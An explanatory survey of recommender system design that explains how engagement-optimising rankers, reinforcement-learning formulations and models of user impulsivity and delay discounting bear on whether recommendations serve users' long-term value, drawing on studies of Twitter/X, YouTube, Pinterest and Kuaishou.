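# Designing recommender systems for long-term value when users differ in how strongly they seek immediate rewards

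## What the recommender learns from and what the user learns from

A recommender system is software that selects the few items each person sees from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the next song on a streaming service or the posts at the top of a social feed. Most of these systems favour items that the person is likely to respond to immediately. Researchers and some companies have tried to build systems that select items for their effect over weeks or months instead. This is difficult partly because late effects are hard to measure and hard to attribute to any one recommendation. It is also difficult because the system learns from users' choices, and people often choose what appeals now over what they will value later, some of them much more than others.

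### Predicting and ranking

Recommender systems usually learn from records of past behaviour. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the task as learning a scoring function s(u, i, c), which estimates how well item i would do with user u in context c, such as the time of day or the device. Most platforms collect few explicit ratings, so the training data consist mainly of what people clicked, bought or watched. The system ranks many candidate items by score and shows the highest-ranked ones.

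One influential scoring method gives every user and item a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, fitted to past interactions. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose one entry stood for romance and another for comedy. A user at (0.9, 0.2) and a film at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.74, while the same user and a film at (−0.7, 0.5) would score −0.53. Real entries have no labels, because the fitting procedure finds whatever numbers predict the data. Newer systems produce the two lists with neural networks, one for users and one for items, and compare them in much the same way.

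X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published large parts of its code, which makes it a convenient example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version assembles a timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts that the user follows and from others that match the user's interests. A model predicts 15 probabilities for each post, one for each kind of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. Filters remove posts that are stale, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in the advertisements. The score that orders the posts is, before some later adjustments, a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities:

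S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights matter as much as the predictions. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, the weights are all zero, a placeholder that the live system overrides. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists the weights that X published for its 2023 system, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet, and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published new weights, which reduced the weight for a reply to 5.0.

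Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two posts even when the predictions about users stay the same. In an invented example, the first post has a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a retweet and 20% of a like, while the second has 0.5%, 10% and 40%. Under the 2023 weights, the first post ranks higher, 0.42 to 0.37. If the platform cuts the reply weight to 5.0 and leaves the other two alone, the second ranks higher, 0.33 to 0.25. Li and Gao describe predicting the reactions as a forecasting task, and deciding what each reaction is worth as a judgment by the platform.

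### Acting for later rewards

A ranking of this sort treats each recommendation as if its consequences ended with the response. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, show what that leaves out by splitting a month's reward into factors:

reward per month = reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month

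A system that looks only at immediate feedback will raise the first factor even when this lowers the other two. In their example, an online shop tunes its recommender to immediate sales, and the recommender finds a small set of items that sell well and shows little else. Customers who never see the rest of the stock have no reason to return for it, which lowers total sales.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions whose effects arrive later. In the standard account, which Sutton and Barto (2018) give in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, an agent (the decision-maker) interacts with an environment (everything else) in a series of steps. At each step the agent has some description of the current state and selects an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's rule for selecting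 actions, given the state, is its policy. Learning means changing the policy so as to increase the expected value of this sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because it counts only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

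Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, fit a music service into this scheme. The state is the user's history and the action is the next track. The reward is 1 if the user likes the track, plus a tenth of the fraction played, so a track played to the end earns 1.1 with a like and 0.1 without one. The next state adds the track and the user's response to that history. With γ = 0.9, a like ten tracks from now counts for about 0.35 of a like on the present track. The sum covers only an unbroken run of recommended tracks, so "long-term" here means the rest of the session and doesn't include whether the listener comes back next week.

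Reinforcement learning is still uncommon in live recommenders. De Pasquale and colleagues call the approach largely experimental, and Matveev and colleagues list sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward, heavy infrastructure demands, and the difficulty of judging a new policy from old data as obstacles. They add that two systems already in use, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker whose training gives more weight to viewing events that were associated with long-term satisfaction in past data. The Netflix team found this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning.

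### Two things called reward

The mathematics does not guarantee that the reward is a good one. Sutton and Barto warn that the reward must truly indicate what the designer wants. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In a recommender, the reward is typically a like, a purchase, or minutes of watching. This is the *system reward*. The item may also make the user laugh, teach them a skill, or waste their evening. This effect on the user is the *user reward*, and the logs do not record it.

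The reward the system records can be higher or lower than the reward the user experiences. *MTRec* (2025), a paper on a recommender that tries to estimate the user's reward (which it calls the "mental reward"), describes a person who clicks on a news story for its headline and feels worse for having read it. The system reward is positive and the user reward is negative. Another person skips a video after seeing something similar on a different platform. The system records a failure, though the person may be fond of that kind of video.

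*MTRec* proposes to recover the hidden reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make an agent's observed choices sensible. This requires an assumption about how people choose, and *MTRec* assumes that users maximise the mental reward they accumulate. That assumption is doubtful for a person who keeps taking the tempting item and wishing otherwise, and the method is liable to mistake such lapses for preferences. The test of the system on a live short-video platform does not resolve this problem. Average viewing time rose by 7% over a week, but it could have risen because people were more satisfied or because they found it harder to stop.

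### The user as a learner

Users also change their behaviour in response to reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), a review of research on humans and other animals, describes their choices in nearly the same terms as above: states, actions, transitions between states, and utilities that the chooser tries to collect over the long run. The recommender and the user are therefore both learners, and each is part of the other's environment. The recommender adjusts to what the user clicks, and the user learns that opening the app at the bus stop tends to produce something funny.

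Psychologists distinguish two ways in which people learn to choose actions. In habitual or "model-free" learning, as *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) defines it, a person keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each action has been and tends to repeat the ones with high estimates. The estimate changes with the gap between the reward received and the reward expected, which *Of goals and habits* (2013) calls the prediction error. In planning, or "model-based" learning, a person uses knowledge of what leads to what to work out the likely results of an action before taking it. Habit is quick and takes little effort, but it adjusts only through new experience. Planning is slower but can respond immediately to new information.

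*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022), a review of eating behaviour, uses buying coffee as an example. Stopping at the same coffee shop on the way to work is probably habit, but deciding to make coffee at home after finding the shop shut takes planning. Similarly, a habitual user of a feed may keep opening the app after its recommendations become dull, until enough poor visits have lowered their estimate of its value. Dividing behaviour into habit and planning is a simplification, though. Experiments in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) found evidence that people use model-free learning and also plan over whole sequences of actions, which can look like habit, so the word "habit" probably covers several processes.

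### How delay lowers the worth of a reward

A person who plans perfectly well may still prefer a small reward now to a large one later. Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present worth to a person as its delivery moves further off. The usual formula is a hyperbola, which *Pediatric Obesity*, an article on the economics of eating, credits to Mazur:

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is its value to the person today. The person's discount rate is k, and a higher k means that V falls faster with delay. Researchers estimate k from a series of choices between smaller, sooner amounts and larger, later ones.

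Suppose the choice is between 4 units today and 10 units in 5 days. A person with k = 0.1 values the 10 units at 10/1.5, or about 6.7, and waits. A person with k = 1 values them at 10/6, or about 1.7, and takes the 4. The two options are worth the same to a person with k = 0.3.

Now put the same offer to both people ten days earlier, so that each reward is ten days further away.

| | 4 units today | 10 units in 5 days | 4 units in 10 days | 10 units in 15 days |
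|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth now if k = 0.1 | 4 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Worth now if k = 1 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

When both rewards are far off, even a steep discounter prefers the larger, later one, but the preference reverses as the smaller one gets close. So a user can sincerely plan to watch a lecture on Sunday and then watch clips instead when the day comes. An exponential curve, V = Ae^(−kD), cannot produce this reversal, because a given extra delay shrinks both rewards by the same proportion. *Neurocognitive function among individuals with problematic social media use* (2026) cites several studies in which a hyperbolic curve fits people's choices better than an exponential one.

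People also differ widely in k. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (2025), a study of patients with brain injuries, notes that the logarithm of k is close to normally distributed in the population. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so it is natural to compare people by the ratio of their k values, which is ten for the two people in the example.

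The parameters k and γ are easy to confuse, especially because Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate". A patient person has a low k, whereas a farsighted recommender has a high γ. The designer sets γ, which applies per step, and a step may be one track or one visit. A person's k must be estimated rather than set, and it applies per unit of time. Powers of γ also give an exponential discount curve, which has a different shape from the curve for k.

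Most importantly, raising the recommender's discount factor γ does not change any user's discount rate k, nor does it correct a poorly chosen reward. If the reward is watch time and γ is close to 1, the recommender will maximize watch time over months. For a user who discounts steeply, that may well mean an endless supply of items with immediate appeal.

### One policy, many kinds of user

Suppose a platform offers two users the same pair of items, a clip worth 4 units immediately and a documentary whose benefit comes 5 days later. The first user has k = 1 and would get 10 units from the documentary. The second has k = 0.1 but would get only 3 units, having little interest in the subject. The documentary is worth 1.7 units today to the first user and 2 to the second, so both click on the clip.

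The log now contains two identical clicks. For the second user, the clip was the better item by any measure, so recommending more clips serves that user well. The first user gave up 10 units for 4, and recommending more clips to them would reinforce a tendency to choose immediate appeal over lasting value. Recommending documentaries to everyone would annoy the second user without benefiting them. To treat the two users differently, the policy needs other behaviour that distinguishes them, because their clicks are the same.

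## Check whether engagement tracks what users value

Before replacing a recommender's objective, a designer should check whether the current one already tracks what users value. Most recommenders rely on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. This assumption fails when a user picks a clip worth 4 units to them over a documentary worth 10, but it holds when a user picks the same clip because documentaries bore them. If nearly everyone on a platform chooses what they value more, engagement is a good proxy for value, and a system built to correct it would add work for little benefit.

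### How sessions can get longer while value falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform cannot observe happiness, so it uses session length instead, and this measure of engagement can mislead it. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

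The user in the model has an impulsive side, System 1, and a forward-looking side, System 2. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones. A session works as follows:

1. Each item has an average value v̄ to System 2 and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
2. After each item, System 2 still wants more with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and any further items are worth nothing to it. This is how the model represents diminishing returns.
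3. Each item appeals to System 1 with probability p. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item, whatever System 2 wants.
4. When an item does not appeal to System 1, System 2 decides whether to stay or leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness". On average, System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average because System 1 keeps them there, and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives:

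expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, System 2 does not open the app, and both quantities are zero. Moreishness lengthens the session but lowers its value. The table gives an invented example with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
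| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds System 2's interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Either of the first two changes doubles session length from 5 items to 10. One doubles the value to the user and the other halves it, so the platform cannot tell from session length alone which has happened. If the platform keeps raising moreishness, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero value. In this example, that happens at p = 10/11, with sessions of 15 items.

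Making content more moreish can help users if the more gripping items are also better. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness, p, as 3 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, where sessions last 6.2 items and are worth 11.5. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.94, where sessions last almost 20 items and are worth nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that there are only two ways for the most engaging content to differ from the most valuable. Either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Conversely, engagement is a safe guide if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. They put a ceiling on the loss:

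loss in value ≤ 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Here α is the highest moreishness of any available content, β is the largest difference between any content's value and a typical value v₀, and T is the session length with the best content. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the user loses at most about 1.2 units if the system maximises engagement, compared with the roughly 10 units that the best content is worth.

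A longer slate of suggestions gives System 2 better options, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will tempt System 1. In the examples that Kleinberg and colleagues computed, choosing the slate size to maximize engagement tended to produce a longer slate than was best for the user, though they also constructed a case where it produced a shorter one.

The model assumes that System 2 foresees how long System 1 will keep the user on the platform, and that using the platform today does not make the user want it more tomorrow. Economists' models of addiction do not make the second assumption, and there is field evidence against both.

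### Time that people would rather not spend

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much social media use people would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They studied use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants, chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it on the spot. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits. This is hard to explain if people already use these apps exactly as much as they want to.

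Allcott and colleagues also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The fall doesn't show that the time was unwanted, since people will cut back on almost anything if they are paid to. But use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Also, 24% of participants valued the bonus above an equivalent fixed payment because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

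From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, meaning using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance, account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. Because overuse today also increases demand tomorrow, this estimate is larger than the 22 minutes that the limits saved. It depends on modelling assumptions, including that habits fade at a constant rate.

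Individuals differ widely from this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the resulting loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to American users, beyond what it costs them, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. So people can heavily overuse a product and still be better off with it, like the user in the third row of the table.

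The participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and short-form video has spread widely since. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increases the estimated effect. A more important limitation for designers is that the experiment measured time spent in whole apps, so it cannot separate the recommender's effect from the effects of notifications, messages from friends, or having little else to do.

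### What users say about a ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, answering questions that included whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

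Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks to the chronological tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the algorithm's political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The algorithm's political picks were also much angrier. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Higher engagement therefore went with a slightly higher stated preference for the timeline as a whole, but a lower one for political tweets.

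Users' ratings are an imperfect measure of what is valuable. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The pool held only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so a ranking drawn from a larger pool might do better. Still, people can prefer, even on reflection, to hear only from those who agree with them.

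### Choosing for later and choosing for now

Another way to test revealed preference is to compare two choices by the same person. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) did this in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, using records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers listed films to watch later, then chose what to watch from the discs they had at home. They could keep up to three at a time and paid no late fees. If people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, they should favor documentaries more when adding films to the list than when choosing what to watch now.

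Milkman and colleagues had 145 people rate films as "should" films, which offer mainly long-term benefits, or "want" films, which offer mainly short-term ones. They used the ratings of 500 films to predict scores for a film rental company's whole catalogue, then examined 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months. Customers kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation closer it was to the "should" end. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers with two films at home returned them in the reverse of the order they had requested them 13.3% of the time when the first film requested was the more "should"-like of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less "should"-like.

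These effects are small, but they probably understate the reversals, because in some pairs the customer had already watched the first film when the second arrived. Customers with more rental experience delayed less, which suggests that they were learning about their own tendency to put off documentaries and had no good reason for the delay. The scores come from American survey volunteers, so they may not match how a given Australian customer saw a film such as Kokoda.

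The study shows that what a recommender learns about users' choices depends on which choices it records. A streaming service that trains only on plays learns what people choose to watch now, but their watchlists, which record what they choose to watch later, may be a better guide to lasting value.

### A gap without any weakness of will

Engagement can mislead even when users always choose what is best for them. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) consider a platform that shows two items at every visit. The user takes the better one, or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche items have an average value of −1 to most people, but a small share s of users love them and get (1 − s)/s from each, or 99 if s is 1%. Each item's value also varies randomly, so a user does not always make the same choice.

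When a platform offers two popular items, a user takes one on about 84% of visits. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, this falls to about 76% for users who dislike the niche. Enthusiasts take something almost every time, but there are too few of them to offset this drop. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor below 1, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items if enthusiasts are rare enough.

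Showing only popular items loses much more value than it gains in engagement. A niche item gives (1 − s)/s to each user in a share s, which averages to nearly 1 unit per visit across all users, while two popular items together provide only about 1.9. Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item, then returns to only popular items if the user seems uninterested in the niche. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy gets 0.12% less engagement than showing only popular items and gives users 53.4% more value.

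The 53.4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that each enthusiast gains more when enthusiasts are rarer. In simulations with other distributions of taste, Besbes and colleagues again found cases where a tiny gain in engagement greatly reduced the value users received. This can happen because every click counts the same, whether the item is worth 1 or 99. The remedy here is to let people discover more of the catalogue, since limiting their time would not help them.

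### The case for trusting choices

Revealed preference has several advantages. Choices produce orders of magnitude more data than surveys, and people bear the consequences of their choices but not of their survey answers. A designer who overrides users' choices also has to rely on some other judgment, often the designer's own. Even Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count.

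The best evidence for the defence comes from online shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, analyses a large experiment in which a retailer randomly gave some customers personalised rankings and others a standard list of bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search and buy more. Using a model of search, the paper estimates that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that personalised rankings still substantially increased consumer surplus, which is what purchases are worth to buyers beyond the price they pay. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) similarly finds, using another model of search, that rankings designed to maximise the number of transactions also make consumers better off.

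These estimates of surplus are weaker support than they appear. Models of this kind estimate what products are worth to people from what they search for and buy, so they assume that choices reveal what people value and cannot test it. What people do after a purchase is better evidence. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, ran a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, an online furniture retailer. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought than customers who saw bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Customers have had time to think about a purchase before they return it, so the fall in returns suggests that the rankings helped people find things they still liked later.

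Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests why social media might be different. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will learn mostly from them. Lerman argues for this rather than measuring it, but it fits the contrast between a feed, where a user may react to dozens of items in a few minutes, and a furniture shop, where they may spend a week choosing a table.

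### Where to expect a gap and how to find it

The gap between engagement and what users value should be small where people pay, take their time and can change their minds, as with furniture. It should also be small where people come with a specific purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest on a conference poster that the most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one, while the most-viewed clickbait probably is not. The gap should be large in free, endless feeds that start the next item automatically, and larger still for some of their content, such as political tweets. Catalogues of music, books or films can have the kind of gap Besbes and colleagues describe, even if none of their users have trouble stopping. These expectations are rough because the studies measured different things and their results can't be put on one scale.

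A platform can check its own product in several ways.

| Check | Sign of a gap | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users to rate items or sessions | A change raises engagement but lowers ratings | Biases in the ratings themselves |
| Ask users how long they wanted to stay | Sessions run well past that length | People who stay away because they know they would overuse it |
| Let users set limits in advance | Many set binding limits and keep them | People unaware that they overuse the product |
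| Pay users to cut down for a few weeks | Well-being improves, or users want the bonus as a restraint | Effects that take longer than the trial |
| Count active users as well as session length | Sessions lengthen while fewer people visit | People who keep coming out of habit |

Surveys are the cheapest of these checks, but the platform should use them to compare average ratings between randomly assigned versions of the product, rather than between shorter and longer sessions. In the example with p = 5/6, where moreishness has halved the value of a session, comparing versions would reveal the fall from 10 to 5. Comparing sessions by length would make longer sessions look better, because the formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues imply that average value still rises with length up to about 26 items, and only about 3% of sessions last longer than that.

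The limits users set for themselves are more direct evidence of unwanted use, but the results depend on how the platform offers them. Allcott and colleagues guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that just making the feature available would have had less effect. Few people use the limits already built into phones and apps, so low uptake of a setting buried in a menu is poor evidence that users are content. People are also not fully aware of the problem. Participants who received neither treatment kept underestimating their future use, by about 4% on average, even right after being reminded of their recent use.

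Paying people to use a product less can show whether they feel better when they do. In the bonus group, overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Measures of happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Lower use after the payments end is a sign of habit. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit is not harmful in itself, and a habit of practising the piano would produce the same result.

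These checks don't show which items are responsible. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest changing the interface and comparing the effects across types of content. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Unlike autoplay, a suggested break gives System 2 a chance to end the session. If many users leave at that point, it suggests they had already had enough.

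Platforms should also look at how answers vary between users. When Allcott and colleagues asked participants how much they would ideally have used their phones over the previous three weeks, about 42% wanted no change and about 40% wanted a cut of more than 20%. Averaging the two groups' answers would suggest a moderate problem that few of them have.

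## Set up recommendation as a long-term decision problem

If engagement is a poor guide, the designer needs a description of recommendation that accounts for later effects. The usual choice is the Markov decision process, which formalizes Sutton and Barto's loop of states, actions and rewards. It includes the state s, the action a, the system reward R(s, a), the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

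The long-term value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the expected total discounted reward the system can get from s′ onward. "Markov" means we assume that, given the current state and action, the rest of the past doesn't affect what happens next, so the state has to include anything from the past that does.

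### How three platforms fill in the parts

Engineers have defined these parts in quite different ways. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Pinterest built for a video feed. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes one for YouTube's homepage.

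| | Ben Ayed and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Ie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | One video | One request, which returns six videos | One visit to the homepage |
| State | The user's interests, plus recent videos and responses | Profile, last three requests, context, candidate videos | Past behaviour and fixed attributes |
| Action | A video | Eight ranking weights | A slate of videos |
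| Reward | Predicted chance that the user saves the video | Time until the user returns, which the system minimises | Engagement with the chosen video |
| Horizon | Until the user leaves | Unlimited | A fixed number of days |
| Discount | 0.75 per video | None within a session, 0.95 between sessions | Grows with the time between visits |

Ie and colleagues argue that the inputs of an existing recommender usually work well as the state, because engineers have already refined them to predict how users respond. This argument is more convincing for predicting the next click than for predicting a slow loss of interest, which those inputs may barely reflect. Adding more history helps, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of past items included.

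The transitions must cover how the user changes and whether they leave. Ben Ayed and colleagues use the platform's existing prediction model as a simulated user. The model predicts the user's response to each video, including whether they exit, and the simulator adds that response to the history. The description of the user's general interests stays fixed during a session, so the policy can learn that users respond poorly to a fourth cooking video in a row, but not that a month of cooking videos changes what someone likes.

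Some systems account for future outcomes by changing only the recommender's reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, credits each recommendation with a discounted sum of the engagement that follows it in the session. Choosing a reward is a large, separate subject, so the rest of this section mostly assumes that the reward is engagement.

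### Too many slates

A system that chooses whole slates has a huge number of possible actions. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill ten ordered places from 1,000 candidates. A platform could never try them all, and it has only tens of milliseconds to find a good one.

Pinterest's system avoids the problem by choosing one video at a time, and Kuaishou's system avoids it by choosing only the weights in a ranking formula like the one X uses. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026) describes two other common approaches. One represents each slate as a short list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar slates. The other breaks a slate's value down into the values of its items, as in Ie and colleagues' SlateQ method.

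SlateQ rests on two assumptions. The user consumes at most one item from each slate, and the reward and the user's next state depend only on that item, regardless of what else was on offer. The value of slate A is then a weighted average:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i)

Here P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from the slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value if they do. The system now has to learn one value per item instead of one per slate. Most recommenders already predict what users will pick, so the probabilities are easy to obtain.

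The formula also separates an item's immediate appeal from its long-term value. In a common choice model, the probability of picking an item is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on the slate, including the option of picking nothing. Ie and colleagues give an example with a clip and two documentaries. The clip has an appeal of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8. Each documentary has an appeal of 1 and a long-term value of 1, and picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a long-term value of 0.

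| Slate | Chance that the user picks something | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|
| Clip and one documentary | 3/4 | 0.65 |
| Two documentaries | 2/3 | 0.67 |

More people pick something when the slate includes the clip, but the clip lowers the slate's value by drawing choices away from the documentary. A simple ranking by appeal times value would put the clip first and so fail to produce the better slate. Ie and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best slate reasonably quickly, though they used the simple ranking for YouTube.

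SlateQ's first test used simulated users who picked items by topic and could not see their quality in advance. High-quality items made sessions last longer. SlateQ produced 6.3% more engagement than random slates. A method that learned a separate value for each of the 1,140 possible slates produced 2.2% more than random slates and took about six times as long to train as SlateQ. In a three-week test on YouTube, SlateQ increased engagement time compared with a ranker tuned for immediate engagement.

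The assumptions suit a homepage where people watch one video at a time, but they suit playlists less well because people consume several items together. Ie and colleagues also acknowledge that a thumbnail may leave a user curious even if they don't click on it. SlateQ further assumes that users who struggle with temptation are no worse off after seeing an item and resisting it.

### States the system cannot see

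Part of the state is usually hidden. Satiation is a fairly simple case. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level S, which starts at zero, rises when the user consumes the item and fades when they don't:

next S = ρ(S + u)

enjoyment = b − λS

Here u is 1 if the user has just consumed the item and 0 otherwise, ρ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, b is the enjoyment of the item when fresh, and λ is how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment. With b = 3, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 3, a song played three times in a row gives enjoyment of 3, 1.5 and 0.75. After one step of rest it would give 1.69, and after two, 2.34.

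Satiation makes planning worthwhile. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and a listener's favourite song is worth 1.75 when fresh, while another song is worth 1. A system that always plays the song currently worth more will play the favourite twice, and three plays will have a total value of 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Playing the other song second, between two plays of the favourite, gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. If the parameters are known and nothing is random, the system can calculate satiation from the history. In practice, satiation also varies for reasons outside the system, such as the listener hearing the song on the radio, so the system can only estimate it.

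A decision process with a hidden state is called *partially observable*. The system keeps a belief, typically a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every response. The policy chooses actions based on this belief.

### Choc and Kale

Hidden states are especially troublesome when they change slowly. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, illustrate this with a recommender that has two kinds of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but makes the user less satisfied with the service over time. "Kale" is less appealing but makes them more satisfied. The system never observes satisfaction, s, which depends on a running balance p of past recommendations:

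next p = 0.9p + 1 after Kale, or 0.9p − 1 after Choc

s = 1/(1 + e^(−0.25p))

Expected engagement is 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale, so Choc always earns four times as much at the time. The formulas give these long-run averages:

| Pattern | Satisfaction | Engagement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always Choc | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Alternate the two | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| Two Kale, then one Choc | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| Always Kale | 0.92 | 1.8 |

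Mladenov and colleagues find that Kale is the better choice when satisfaction is below a certain level, and Choc is better above it. A dissatisfied user barely engages even with Choc, so the system gives up little by showing Kale. For a very satisfied user, more Kale adds almost nothing to satisfaction. The reward is engagement, and satisfaction matters only because it increases engagement. The third pattern is the best of the four for the platform, but it leaves the user less satisfied than Kale alone would.

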